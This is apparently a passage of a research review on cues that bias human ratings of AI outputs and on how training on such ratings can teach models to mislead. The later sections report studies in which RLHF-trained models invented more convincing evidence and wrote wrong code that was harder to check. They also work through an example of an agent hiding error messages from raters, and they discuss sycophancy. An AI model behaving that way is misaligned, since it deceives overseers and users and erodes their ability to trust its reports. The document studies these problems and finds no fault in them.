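Formatting seems to matter less than people often assume. Fradkin and colleagues found that, after accounting for accuracy and length, responses in the Arena data with more lists or headings won only slightly more than half the time. A table raised the win rate to 54%, but 42% of users preferred the same response without one, and 46% disliked emoji. These differences in taste partly cancel out when many people vote.

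In the French votes, bold text had a clearer association with winning. After Zilinskas and colleagues accounted for other formatting, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 19% higher odds of winning. When they also accounted for length and language, the increase was 11%, which corresponds to a winning rate of about 53%. Headings were associated with 7% higher odds, and lists had no significant association with winning.

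Bold text raised a response's odds of winning by 16% when people voted after a single exchange, compared with 3% when they had continued the conversation. Perhaps people rely less on appearance once they have read more, but those who continue a conversation may also differ from those who don't.

Neither study can establish that formatting misleads anyone. If formatting had merely fooled voters, removing its influence statistically should have brought the French ranking closer to the results of capability tests, but it did not. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that only an experiment could show whether formatting misleads people, and nobody seems to have published one on headings and lists with human raters.

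### References

References look like evidence, so they could make an answer seem more reliable whether or not they support it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see answers with zero, one or five references. Some people got links to relevant web pages, while others got links that the system had found for somebody else's questions.

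Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers more when they had references, but five references raised trust no more than one. Random references also raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. People checked the references on fewer than 10% of the answers that had any, and those who checked reported lower trust. They may have checked because they already doubted the answer.

The effect was small, as the reported statistics imply that the number of references explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings. Answers with references also took slightly longer to appear, which could have influenced people too. Ding and colleagues did not measure whether the answers were right, so they could not tell whether references made people more likely to accept wrong ones.

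Votes on AI models that search the web show a similar pattern. In *Search Arena* (2025), references that supported the text and references that were irrelevant to it had almost the same association with winning (coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27). References that contradicted the text had no significant association with winning or losing. References are probably the most useful cue for a careful rater because they lead directly to the evidence, but they don't help a rater who never opens the links.

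### Confident wording

The experiment by Steyvers and colleagues varied tone as well as length. The same answer could begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and people's confidence in the answer rose with each step. The evidence for an effect of tone was much stronger than the evidence for an effect of length.

Steyvers and colleagues also showed when tone is a useful cue. The probability that a model assigned to its own answer was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations, which didn't convey this internal confidence, told right answers from wrong ones only 59% to 60% of the time. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people did better. So raters are right to consider tone, provided that the model's wording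 is hesitant when its internal confidence is low.

A moderately confident AI response can persuade people more than a very confident one. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 people judge factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI response. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed people's beliefs the most. Very confident responses also changed people's degree of belief, but were less likely to make them switch sides. People may grow suspicious of responses that express no doubt. However, changing one's mind about a claim is not the same as giving the response a high rating.

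Tentative wording seems to have a small effect on Arena votes. Fradkin and colleagues found that it reduced a response's chance of winning from 50% to about 47.5% when accuracy and style were held equal. Tone is likely to matter more when raters have little else to go on. Arena voters choose the better of two complete answers, whereas participants in the 2024 experiment had to estimate how likely an answer was to be correct, on questions they mostly could not answer themselves.

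People can also mistake polish for authority. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), people read texts about artificial sweeteners, either in the original or after AI systems had passed them from one to another about a hundred times. They rated the transmitted texts 0.5 to 1.0 points more credible on a seven-point scale. This happened both for a text that began full of caveats and for one that was assertive from the start, so greater certainty is unlikely to be the whole reason.

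A confident AI system may make people more confident in their own judgement. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) describes an experiment with 1,364 people. Those who saw an AI answer reported more confidence in their own answers, particularly if they also saw how confident the AI was. If this carries over to ratings, asking raters how sure they are may not reveal which of their judgements are unreliable.

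### Agreement and praise

Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI model to tell people what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) analysed an early set of human preference data and found that matching the user's views was among the features that best predicted which response a rater would choose. It also found that, when a user held a false belief, human raters and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written response that endorsed the belief to one that corrected it. The models involved are obsolete, but this remains unusually direct evidence that agreeing with the user can lead to a higher rating for a wrong answer.

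Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied users of newer systems in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In two experiments, 1,604 participants received AI advice about conflicts with other people. One of the experiments used real conflicts from the participants' own lives. Participants rated sycophantic responses as higher in quality, trusted the system more and were more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make amends.

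We can learn little about accuracy from these experiments, because a quarrel between friends rarely has a correct answer. In the sound experiment, experimenters could switch off the jingle without changing the outcome of the spin, but making a response agree with the user changes its advice. Participants may therefore have preferred the content rather than been misled by a cue.

Praise is easier to separate from substance, since "great question" can precede any answer. Good evidence on praise alone is scarce. Fradkin and colleagues found that a positive tone had almost no effect on Arena votes after they accounted for other features, but a positive tone doesn't always involve praising the user. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew for flattering people shows that users can like such a model in a trial, but not which part of its behaviour they liked.

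Agreement can also be informative. An AI system should tell users when they are right, and if a user's beliefs are usually true, a response that agrees with them is usually correct.

### Waiting time and visible reasoning

People often take effort as a sign of quality, and a delay can look like effort. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), participants waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds for a chatbot's response. They found the responses more thoughtful after 9 or 20 seconds than after 2, and most useful after 9. Trust hardly changed. Many current models do answer better when they spend longer on a problem, but a pause that the interface adds is not evidence of a better answer.

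Many AI products now show a model's reasoning, or a summary of it, before the answer. Displayed reasoning is more like a slot machine's animations than a delay is, but no published experiment appears to compare people's ratings of the same answer with and without it.

The study by Friedman and colleagues comes closest. Each AI answer gave a step-by-step analysis and then a conclusion, and the researchers created the wrong answers by changing only the conclusion. Readers could have noticed that the conclusion did not follow from the text directly above it, but they still approved of well over half of the wrong answers. They resemble the gamblers, who had the stake and the payout on the screen. Because the experiment had no version without the analysis, it cannot show whether the visible reasoning made people less careful or helped them catch some errors they would otherwise have missed.

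An AI system's reasoning may persuade people even when it is wrong. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment by Danry and colleagues in which misleading AI explanations were more persuasive than accurate ones. The misleading explanations were written to defend false claims, whereas the reasoning that products display often contains doubts and corrections that could warn a reader.

### The name on the text

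A label saying who wrote a text is the easiest cue to change without touching the content. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 different styles. They paired 30 of Queneau's versions with versions by GPT-4 and asked 556 people which of the two better matched the intended style:

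| Labels | Chose the GPT-4 version |
|---|---|
| None | 55.3% |
| Correct | 47.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% |

The texts were the same throughout, so the 13.7-point gap between correct and swapped labels comes from the labels alone. But the human label also named Queneau, so some people may have deferred to a famous author rather than to humans in general. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with neutral labels, but only with AI judges. How well a passage captures a style also has no correct answer, so a label can probably sway people more here than it would on a factual question.

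Labels can affect judgements of accuracy too. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that people in a representative British sample judged an article less accurate if it was labelled as AI-generated. Earlier experiments produced mixed results. In these studies, the "human-written" label is the sign of success. A label might be useful if it tells a rater about the author's record, but for the same reason a familiar model name could make a bad answer seem better than it is. Arena avoids this by keeping models anonymous during voting.

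### AI judges

Replacing human raters with AI models does not remove these effects. Haverals and Martin gave the same pairs of texts to 13 AI models. The models chose the GPT-4 version 29.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 64.1% when they were swapped, a gap of 34.3 points, which is two and a half times the human gap. In a second experiment, 14 models judged stories written by one another, and the gap was 25.8 points. The neutral labels produced gaps of similar size, so Queneau's fame does not explain the models' behaviour.

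AI judges also favour length. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) summarises several older studies, including one from 2024 in which Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4 preferred long answers. In another, Dubois and colleagues corrected an AI judge's scores for length and found that agreement with Arena's human votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena voters also like long answers, so the improvement suggests that the AI judge overvalued length even by their standards. These 2024 results don't show whether current models do so to the same degree.

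None of these results should count as evidence of how a cue affects people, because an AI judge may have exaggerated a preference it learned from human ratings or acquired one that people never had.

### Which cues have the best evidence

The ranking below is based on the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect. It gives most weight to experiments in which human raters saw the same answer with and without the cue, and the researchers knew whether the answer was right.

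| Rank | Cue | Best evidence from human raters | Effect on telling right from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Length | Experiments by Steyvers and colleagues and Yang and colleagues, plus public votes | No improvement, despite more confidence |
| 2 | Confident wording | Experiment by Steyvers and colleagues | Helps if the wording matches the model's real chance of being right |
| 3 | Agreement | Experiments by Sharma and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues | Some raters preferred false answers |
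| 4 | Author label | Experiment by Haverals and Martin | Unknown, since style has no correct answer |
| 5 | References | Experiment by Ding and colleagues, plus public votes | Not measured |
| 6 | Headings, lists and bold text | Public votes only | Not measured |
| 7 | Waiting time and visible reasoning | One experiment on waiting time | Not measured |

Length ranks above confident wording because several kinds of evidence support its effect, including a recent experiment with experts. Tone had a stronger effect than length in the 2024 experiment but almost none in Arena votes. The author label was tested in the best-controlled experiment, and it ranks fourth only because nobody can tell which participants were wrong.

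## Near misses and outputs that almost work

A program that handles nine cases out of ten can look like a success even without a jingle or confident wording, much as a near miss can on a slot machine. Gambling researchers have made three separate claims about near misses: they excite players, they make players gamble for longer, and they make players think they have won. Only the last claim would be a direct reason to distrust people's ratings of an AI system, and it has the least evidence.

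### Do near misses excite players?

Of the 51 studies that Barton and colleagues reviewed, 41 dealt with near misses, and the most consistent finding was a rise in skin conductance. According to the review's summary, 10 of 11 studies found this, but in the results section they count only ten studies that measured skin conductance and cite seven in which it rose. The agreement is therefore weaker than the summary suggests. Heart rate showed no pattern, slowing after near misses in two studies, quickening in two and not changing in another two.

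The reaction also depends on which near miss the player sees. Dixon, Larche and colleagues (2017), in *Near-Misses and Stop Buttons in Slot Machine Play*, tested regular gamblers on a nine-line game with two kinds of near miss. One used the parts of a stereo system, which stood out from the other symbols and each arrived with its own sound. The other used gramophones, which blended in. Skin conductance was well above the level after ordinary losses when players saw a stereo near miss, and slightly below it when they saw a gramophone near miss. Perhaps players hardly noticed the gramophones, or perhaps the sounds contributed to the stronger reaction to the stereo parts.

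In brain scans, near misses activate areas that also respond to rewards, including the striatum and the insula. But a player's brain or skin can react strongly even when the player knows they lost.

### Do near misses prolong play?

The psychologist B. F. Skinner suggested in 1953 that almost hitting the jackpot makes people more likely to play on, at no cost to the machine's owner. The most cited test is from 2001. Kassinove and Schare gave people 50 spins on a simulated four-reel machine that produced near misses on 15%, 30% or 45% of spins. The machine then stopped producing both wins and near misses, and players could continue for as long as they liked:

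| Near-miss rate | Average further plays | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5.88 | 8.06 |
| 30% | 10.26 | 11.47 |
| 45% | 6.66 | 8.22 |

Many later papers cite this as evidence that near misses work best at a rate of about 30%. Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019), in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, doubt it. The standard deviations are larger than the averages, and nobody can play fewer than zero spins, so a few very persistent players must have pulled the averages up. The 30% group may have had more of these players. It is also odd that the difference appeared in a phase without near misses, when nothing was left to encourage players. Ghezzi and colleagues later ran three similar experiments. Only one found that the near-miss rate mattered, and in that experiment the most effective rate was 66%.

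The other standard citation is a 2003 experiment by Côté and colleagues on a video lottery machine. After 48 spins, the wins stopped without warning. The group that continued to see near misses played about a third longer than the group that did not.

Pisklak and colleagues found a flaw in the first 48 spins, which included 12 near misses and 9 wins. A near miss came immediately before every win. So

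P(win on the next spin, given a near miss) = 9 / 12 = 75%.

After any other outcome, the chance of a win on the next spin was zero. Players who took a near miss as a sign that a win was coming were right, and it made sense for them to keep playing while near misses kept appearing. On a commercial slot machine, a near miss doesn't help predict the next spin, so the experiment can't show that near misses prolong play there.

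Pisklak and colleagues then ran their own tests, starting with pigeons. When a bird pecked a white circle, three more circles lit up from left to right, and three reds brought food. Once the birds had learned this, the researchers stopped the food. In one condition they replaced the wins with near misses (the first two circles red), and in the other with "far misses" (the last two red). Eight birds averaged 613 pecks with extra near misses and 784 with extra far misses. In a second version, in which losing circles turned blue instead of staying dark, the averages were 678 with extra near misses and 573 with extra far misses. Neither difference was statistically significant.

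The human version used 296 students, who paid 5 cents a play and won 40 cents on a fifth of plays. The wins stopped after 300 plays, when 178 students were still playing. These students then saw either extra near misses or extra far misses, with no significant difference in how long they continued. The data were about 2.4 times as likely if near misses had no effect as if they had one, which is only weak evidence for no effect.

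A last experiment with pigeons raises doubts about the method. One coloured circle always meant food and another always meant none. The birds learned the difference, and about 99% of their pecks at the two circles went to the one that meant food. Yet when the food stopped, they did not keep pecking for longer if that circle appeared on 80% of trials than if it appeared on 20%. If even a perfect signal of food does not prolong responding, the method is probably too insensitive to detect the effect of a near miss. Pisklak and colleagues use this against the older studies that found an effect, but insensitivity better explains a failure to find one, so it counts mostly against their own null results.

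King-Parker and Sharman (2026), in *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette*, report a different criticism, that the task left out features near misses may need to have an effect, such as spinning reels that stop one after another. This is only partly fair, because the circles did light up in sequence.

### Newer replications

Lucas Palmer's experiments are larger than most earlier ones and measure different things. *The near-miss effect in online slot-machine gambling* (Palmer, 2022) compared near misses with other losses on a simulated three-reel machine. After near misses, players said they were more motivated to continue, started the next spin sooner and placed larger bets. They also rated near misses as more pleasant than other losses, contrary to Palmer's prediction. A second experiment confirmed this. According to a later summary (Palmer, 2023), each experiment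 had 148 to 172 participants, and Palmer registered the predictions in advance.

These results are compatible with those of Pisklak and colleagues, who studied how many times people would play in total, because a near miss can speed up the next spin without delaying when a player quits. Similarly, Stange and Dixon (2020), in *Scratch card near-miss outcomes increase the urge to gamble*, found that near misses on scratch cards increased the urge to gamble but not the gambling that followed. Casino records from 36 roulette players also showed no link between near misses and time spent playing, though near misses influenced where some players placed their next bet.

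The finding about pleasantness matters more for AI because most earlier studies found near misses unpleasant. If people can also enjoy a near miss, users may sometimes give a thumbs up because of that enjoyment, even when they know the output failed.

### Do players think they have won?

The four studies of this question in Barton and colleagues' review provide less evidence than their number suggests. For example, the review cites *Optimism, Pessimism, and Gambling* (Gibson and Sanbonmatsu, 2004) as evidence that near misses lead players to report more wins. But according to the study's abstract, optimists remembered more *near* wins than pessimists did after losing, which is not a mistake if they remembered them as near wins.

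In *Near-Miss Effects on Response Latencies and Win Estimations of Slot Machine Players* (Dixon and Schreiber, 2004), another of the four papers, 12 players described near misses as closer to wins than other losses were. They may simply have been describing the screen accurately, since two cherries and a lemon look more like three cherries than one cherry and two lemons do.

A third study suggests that such descriptions are easy to change. *Derived Relations and Attentional Bias for Near-Misses in Slot Machines* (Grant and Provost, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers trained people to associate pictures of near misses with either the word "loss" or the word "almost". Those who had learned "loss" then rated near misses as less like a win. The participants may have guessed what the researchers wanted to hear, so Grant and Provost repeated the training with 24 recreational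 gamblers and tracked their eyes instead. The "loss" group spent less time looking at near misses afterwards. A rating form that offers "almost correct" as an option might have a similar influence, though these studies involved only slot machines.

Other results are evidence against the idea that players commonly mistake near misses for wins. Kurucz and Körmendi (2012), in *Can We Perceive Near Miss?*, had 159 people play four rounds in which near misses made up 0%, 15%, 30% or 45% of spins. According to Barton and colleagues, the players could not tell the rounds apart. Someone who mistook near misses for wins should have found the 45% round much more generous than the others.

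Dixon, Larche and colleagues asked 125 of their gamblers what they believed about near misses. Sixteen percent agreed that near misses reflected their skill and showed that they had been close to winning, and 11% agreed that a near miss meant a win was imminent. Over 70% rejected each statement. The first statement combines two beliefs, so a player who felt close to winning but claimed no skill had no good way to answer. These beliefs are mistakes about what a near miss means, and a player can hold them while correctly counting the spin as a loss.

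Nobody seems to have compared win estimates between games that differ only in their number of near misses, although researchers have done this for disguised losses. The evidence that near misses make people miscount wins is therefore weak, and people are more likely to wrongly think they were close to winning.

### When a near miss is informative

A slot machine player is never close to winning, even when the reels seem to show a near miss. A random number generator runs through billions of values, and the reels only display the result of whichever value is current when the player presses the button. Pisklak and colleagues contrast this with a beginner practising free throws in basketball. When the ball hits the rim, the player learns that the throw was better than one that missed the backboard and is worth repeating with a small change. People who feel encouraged by a near miss on a slot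 machine may be applying a habit that works well in most other situations.

A program that almost works may need only a small fix. A near miss can also be evidence of the model's ability, since a model that nearly solves a problem may well solve it on the next attempt, or solve an easier one.

A rater who gives 8 out of 10 to a program that seems to almost work is making a mistake only if how close a program looks to working doesn't predict how close it is.

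Some errors can't be repaired once someone has acted on the output. A medical dose with the decimal point one place off is ten times too large or too small, which can harm the patient even if the rest of the answer is correct. Giving partial credit for a useful but flawed output makes sense only if someone will find the fault before relying on it, and confident wording can make that less likely. An obviously broken output is sometimes safer than one that almost works, because people are unlikely to use it as it is.

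### Does the partial score predict repair time?

Whether partial credit is justified can be tested by repairing a sample of outputs and timing the work. If T is the time needed to do the task from scratch and R is the time needed to find and fix everything wrong with the output, then

share of the work saved = 1 − R / T.

Suppose a rater scores five AI-written programs that lay out reports and five that import data. Each would take 60 minutes to write by hand. A developer who has not seen the scores then repairs all ten:

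| Rater's score | Report layouts: repair time | Work saved | Data imports: repair time | Work saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 out of 10 | 5 min | 92% | 35 min | 42% |
| 8 out of 10 | 10 min | 83% | 5 min | 92% |
| 6 out of 10 | 20 min | 67% | 50 min | 17% |
| 4 out of 10 | 35 min | 42% | 10 min | 83% |
| 2 out of 10 | 50 min | 17% | 20 min | 67% |

For the report layouts, the scores are an excellent guide to how much work a program saves. A program that scores 9 out of 10 saves 92% of the work, and one that scores 2 out of 10 saves 17%. For the data imports, however, the program that looks best needs 35 minutes of repair, while one that looks poor needs only 10.

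A rank correlation puts a number on this. Rank the programs from highest to lowest score and again from shortest to longest repair. If d is the difference between a program's two ranks and n is the number of programs, then

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)).

A value of 1 means that the two orders match exactly, 0 means that there is no consistent relation, and −1 means that one order is the reverse of the other. The ranks for the report layouts are identical, so ρ is 1. For the data imports, the differences are 3, 1, 2, 2 and 2, their squares add up to 22, and

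ρ = 1 − (6 × 22) / (5 × 24) = −0.1.

The rater should therefore give partial credit for report layouts but not, on this evidence, for data imports. The averages would not have shown the problem, because in both groups the average score is 5.8 out of 10 and the average program saves 60% of the work.

Five programs are far too few for a real test, since a correlation this close to zero could easily be due to chance. The sample also has to include outputs with low scores. A company that repairs only the outputs its raters liked will never discover that some of the rejected ones needed only five minutes of repair. A high correlation is not enough, because a rater who gave every program between 8 and 10 could rank them perfectly and still greatly overstate how finished they were. The column for work saved helps catch this kind of overstatement.

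### Code that passes tests but is not ready

In August 2025, METR published a study in which an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of the tasks, but METR judged none of it ready to merge into the project. The usual problems were missing tests, poor documentation and untidy code. METR estimated that code that passed the tests would need another 20 to 30 minutes of work, about a third of the time an experienced developer would have needed for the whole task.

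By the formula above, these unfinished outputs saved about two thirds of the work, so a rater would have been right to give them substantial partial credit. However, the sample was small, the repair times were estimates, and the model is now long out of date.

A larger METR study from March 2026 had maintainers review agents' solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark that scores code by running tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed, even after METR adjusted for how often they also rejected human-written code that their projects had accepted. Anyone who reads a benchmark score as the share of problems an agent can finish unaided will therefore overestimate that share. But a rejection does not show how far the code was from acceptable, and unlike human contributors, the agents had no chance to respond to the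 maintainers' comments.

Developers do notice outputs that almost work. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of developers, 66% said they were frustrated by AI solutions that are "almost right, but not quite", the most common complaint, and 45% said that debugging AI-generated code took more time. This is some evidence against the idea that near misses fool people, because a developer who complains that an answer was almost right has recognised that it was wrong. But the survey couldn't count faults that nobody found, and it didn't measure how developers rated the answers when they first saw them.

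How generously people rate a system may also depend on what they expect of it. In the gambling study *Implicit Valuation of the Near-Miss is Dependent on Outcome Context*, near misses made people value a slot machine more if it rarely paid out and less if it paid out often. If people rating AI outputs react the same way, they might be impressed when a weak model almost succeeds and disappointed when a strong one does the same, even if both outputs need the same repair.

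### Reasoning with one wrong step

Partial credit for reasoning is harder to judge by appearance, because filling a gap in a proof may take one more sentence or a completely new idea. Mathematics competitions therefore agree in advance which steps earn points. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues had expert judges mark AI models' proofs for the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad this way, and the models earned very few points. When AI models marked the same proofs, the scores were up to 20 times as high, because the AI judges gave points for wrong or unjustified steps. The models that wrote and marked the proofs are now obsolete, and the comparison did not include untrained human raters.

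The closest evidence on human raters comes from an experiment by Friedman and colleagues, in which each wrong answer paired a sound analysis with a false conclusion. By the repair-time test, these answers were very close to right, since correcting the conclusion would take seconds. The professionals who approved them may have given credit for the analysis or missed the contradiction. Only those who missed it were misled, and a form with separate questions about the reasoning and the conclusion could have shown how many there were.

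## What happens when AI systems are trained on misled ratings

Training a model on people's ratings makes whatever earned high scores more common. If raters approve thousands of wrong answers, a model trained on those ratings can make the same kinds of mistakes in answers that nobody has rated.

### How selection magnifies a small bias

A simple selection model, meant only as an illustration, helps to explain the process. Suppose a rater scores an answer as

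rating = quality + b × cue.

The cue could be length or a confident tone, and b measures how strongly it sways the rater. Across the answers an AI system could give to the same prompt, quality has variance s² and the cue has variance 1. Both are independent and normally distributed around zero, so answers with more of the cue are on average neither better nor worse.

If a developer picks answers at random, the cue is above average as often as below it, and the bias has no effect on the average rating. Among answers with high ratings, however, some are good and others merely have a lot of the cue. Of any rating gained by choosing them, the expected share that is real quality is

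share = s² / (s² + b²).

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive the same formula for any normally distributed error that is independent of quality.

With s = 1 and b = 1, half of the gain is real. With s = 0.3 and b = 1, the real share is 0.09 / 1.09, or about 8%. The rater is equally biased in both cases, but the answers differ less in quality in the second, so the cue determines more of the choices. Quality differences that the rater can't detect don't affect the rating, so they don't count towards s.

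Suppose the system writes 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest rating. On average, the highest of 16 lies about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean:

| | s = 1, b = 1 | s = 0.3, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in rating | 2.50 | 1.84 |
| Part from quality | 1.25 | 0.15 |
| Part from the cue | 1.25 | 1.69 |

Even a weak bias can eventually account for most of the gain. With b = 0.3 and s = 1, 92% of the gain is real. If the answers become more alike and s falls to 0.3, the real share drops to 50%, and at s = 0.1 it drops to 10%. This could well happen as a system matures, because developers have already made the improvements that raters notice easily, while longer or more confident answers are still just as easy to produce.

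Some evidence suggests that real training resembles this kind of picking. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained small reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons in which a much larger reward model chose the better answer. They then optimised against the small models and measured the gain with the large one. The results closely fitted a formula for choosing among independent normal draws with noisy feedback. Under that formula, the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from 1,000 comparisons to 1 million would raise it by only about 40%. However, the errors in this study came from limited and noisy data, not from a bias that all raters share.

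In the selection model, quality always rises at least a little, because the share can't be negative, but real training can have worse results. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of a human rater and trained smaller ones to predict its choices. When they optimised answers against a small model, the scores from the large model rose at first and then fell.

One possible reason is that some cues cost quality. Padding can bury an answer, and an invented source makes it worse. If ρ is the correlation between the cue and quality, the formula becomes

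share = (s² + ρbs) / (s² + b² + 2ρbs).

With s = 0.3, b = 1 and ρ = −0.5, the share is about −8%, so quality falls by about 0.08 for every point the rating rises.

### An experiment with timed evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used human raters, which Gao and colleagues did not. It compared how well people judged a model's outputs before and after the model was trained, using two tasks with a known ground truth. In the first, from the QuALITY reading test, the model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. In the second, from the APPS collection of programming problems, it had to write a program that passed every test for the problem, 34 on average.

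For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 35 people through the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They could read the passage and had three minutes to judge each answer. For the programming task, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Everyone in both groups had passed a trial round in which the researchers dropped careless or inaccurate evaluators, and they earned more for correct judgements.

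These evaluators judged only the results of training, which itself needed a cheaper source of feedback. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, a specialised one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and a general one based on Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This was reasonably close to how their evaluators checked programs, since in a pilot study they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

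| | False approval rate, before → after | All wrong judgements, before → after | Change in approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points |

Evaluators approved more outputs after training, but correctness barely changed, and with the general reward model it fell by 1.8 points. The false approval rates cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so failures on different problems can't explain the rise in those rates. With the specialised reward model, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of answers after training, which is worse than chance.

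Carelessness doesn't explain the change, because the programming evaluators spent slightly longer on each program from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540 before training) and wrote slightly more tests.

Changes in the model's outputs are a better explanation. On the reading task, the model invented evidence both before and after training, but after training the evidence was more convincing and the arguments had fewer contradictions. Its wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so evaluators relied more on running tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the full set, but its clear layout made the error easy to find.

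As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained the models on the ground truth. Correctness improved, and the false approval rate rose much less. This suggests that most of the harm from RLHF came from the flawed reward.

### A dispute over missing text

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll set out to build on this experiment but ended up challenging it. Their paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reports that the code for the reading task gave the reward models only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, not the story. The reward models could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story.

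The model in training saw only the beginning of each story. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether this was enough to answer the question, and it judged the text insufficient in about 88% of cases. When they repeated the original training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. This is a sensible strategy for a model that can't work out the answer and is rewarded for its argument.

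Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, this time showing the full story to both models. They also replaced Llama 2, which could not process texts that long, with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

Another run used the newer model and instructions but cut the stories again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't improve, but the original drop in accuracy also depended on the older model or its instructions.

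The reanalysis reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether people would have approved more of the corrected model's wrong answers. For programming, Chandna and colleagues found that the training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens (word fragments), which could have encouraged dense code. But they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

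Wen and colleagues replied that they had built flaws into the reward on purpose. They argued that people with little time can't check a long article either, and that developers without large computing budgets often shorten texts in training. They also pointed out that they had never told the model to deceive anyone or rewarded it for doing so. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper doesn't mention the missing text, although it describes the training as standard.

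The two sides disagree about which of two situations in the selection model is typical. In the first, neither the trained model nor the reward model can identify the right answer, so s is close to zero and nearly all of the gain comes from the cue. In the second, the full story is available, so s is larger and training improves accuracy, as it did in the rerun.

But a larger s doesn't remove the effect of the cue. With b = 1 and the best of 16 answers, when s rises from 0 to 1, the gain from quality rises from 0 to 1.25, while the gain from the cue falls only from 1.77 to 1.25. A model could therefore become both more accurate overall and more convincing when it is wrong. The 72% accuracy doesn't rule this out, so the biggest gap in the reanalysis is the lack of a new human study.

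The reading results are therefore best taken as showing what happens when the reward can't detect correctness, and their size is a poor guide to the size of effects in ordinary training. The reward model had less information than the evaluators it stood in for, because only they had the passage. The programming result is more relevant to practice, but it is based on ten students and only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). All the original models were also small and are now obsolete.

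### Raters who see only part of the work

The user of an AI agent is sometimes in much the same position as that reward model. The agent may read web pages, run commands and change files, while the user sees only a short log or summary. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what RLHF does in this situation. They assume that raters know they see only part of what happened, form a belief about the rest, and rate the work by the value they expect it to have.

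In a small example based on one of theirs, but with invented numbers, an agent tries to install a piece of software and fails half the time. It can leave error messages in the log or hide them. A hidden failure is slightly worse than a visible one, because nobody knows to fix it. A rater who finds nothing in the log thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure, worth −5, and an 80% chance that it never tried, worth 0, so the rater values the empty log at −1.

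| | Real value | Value as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Installation works | +6 | +6 |
| Fails, error shown | −4 | −4 |
| Fails, error hidden | −5 | −1 |
| Average if the agent shows errors | +1 | +1 |
| Average if the agent hides errors | +0.5 | +2.5 |

Showing errors is better for the user, but hiding them earns higher ratings, so training on those ratings teaches the agent to hide them. Hiding errors stops raising ratings only if the rater thinks there is more than an 80% chance that an empty log means a failure was hidden.

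Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, in which the agent's work looks better because raters overestimate it more. The opposite failure is *overjustification*, in which the agent gives up real value to stop raters from underestimating its work. In their example, a successful installation normally leaves no message. If raters suspect that silence means the agent skipped the job, the agent learns to print a long log that the raters would rather not read. Telling raters to be more suspicious can therefore replace deceptive inflation with overjustification.

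They prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever the behaviour that looks best to raters differs from the behaviour that is best. The argument is short. On any task, the rater either overestimates the value of the work by some amount, underestimates it, or gets it right. Averaged over many tasks,

apparent value − real value = overestimation − underestimation.

If training moves an agent from the best behaviour to the best-looking one, the apparent value rises and the real value falls, so the apparent value minus the real value grows. Overestimation must therefore have risen, underestimation fallen, or both. In the example, hiding errors creates a gap of 2.5 − 0.5 = 2, which comes from an overestimate of 4 on half of the attempts.

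The same equation applies to work that is simply right or wrong:

approval rate − share correct = share wrong but approved − share correct but rejected.

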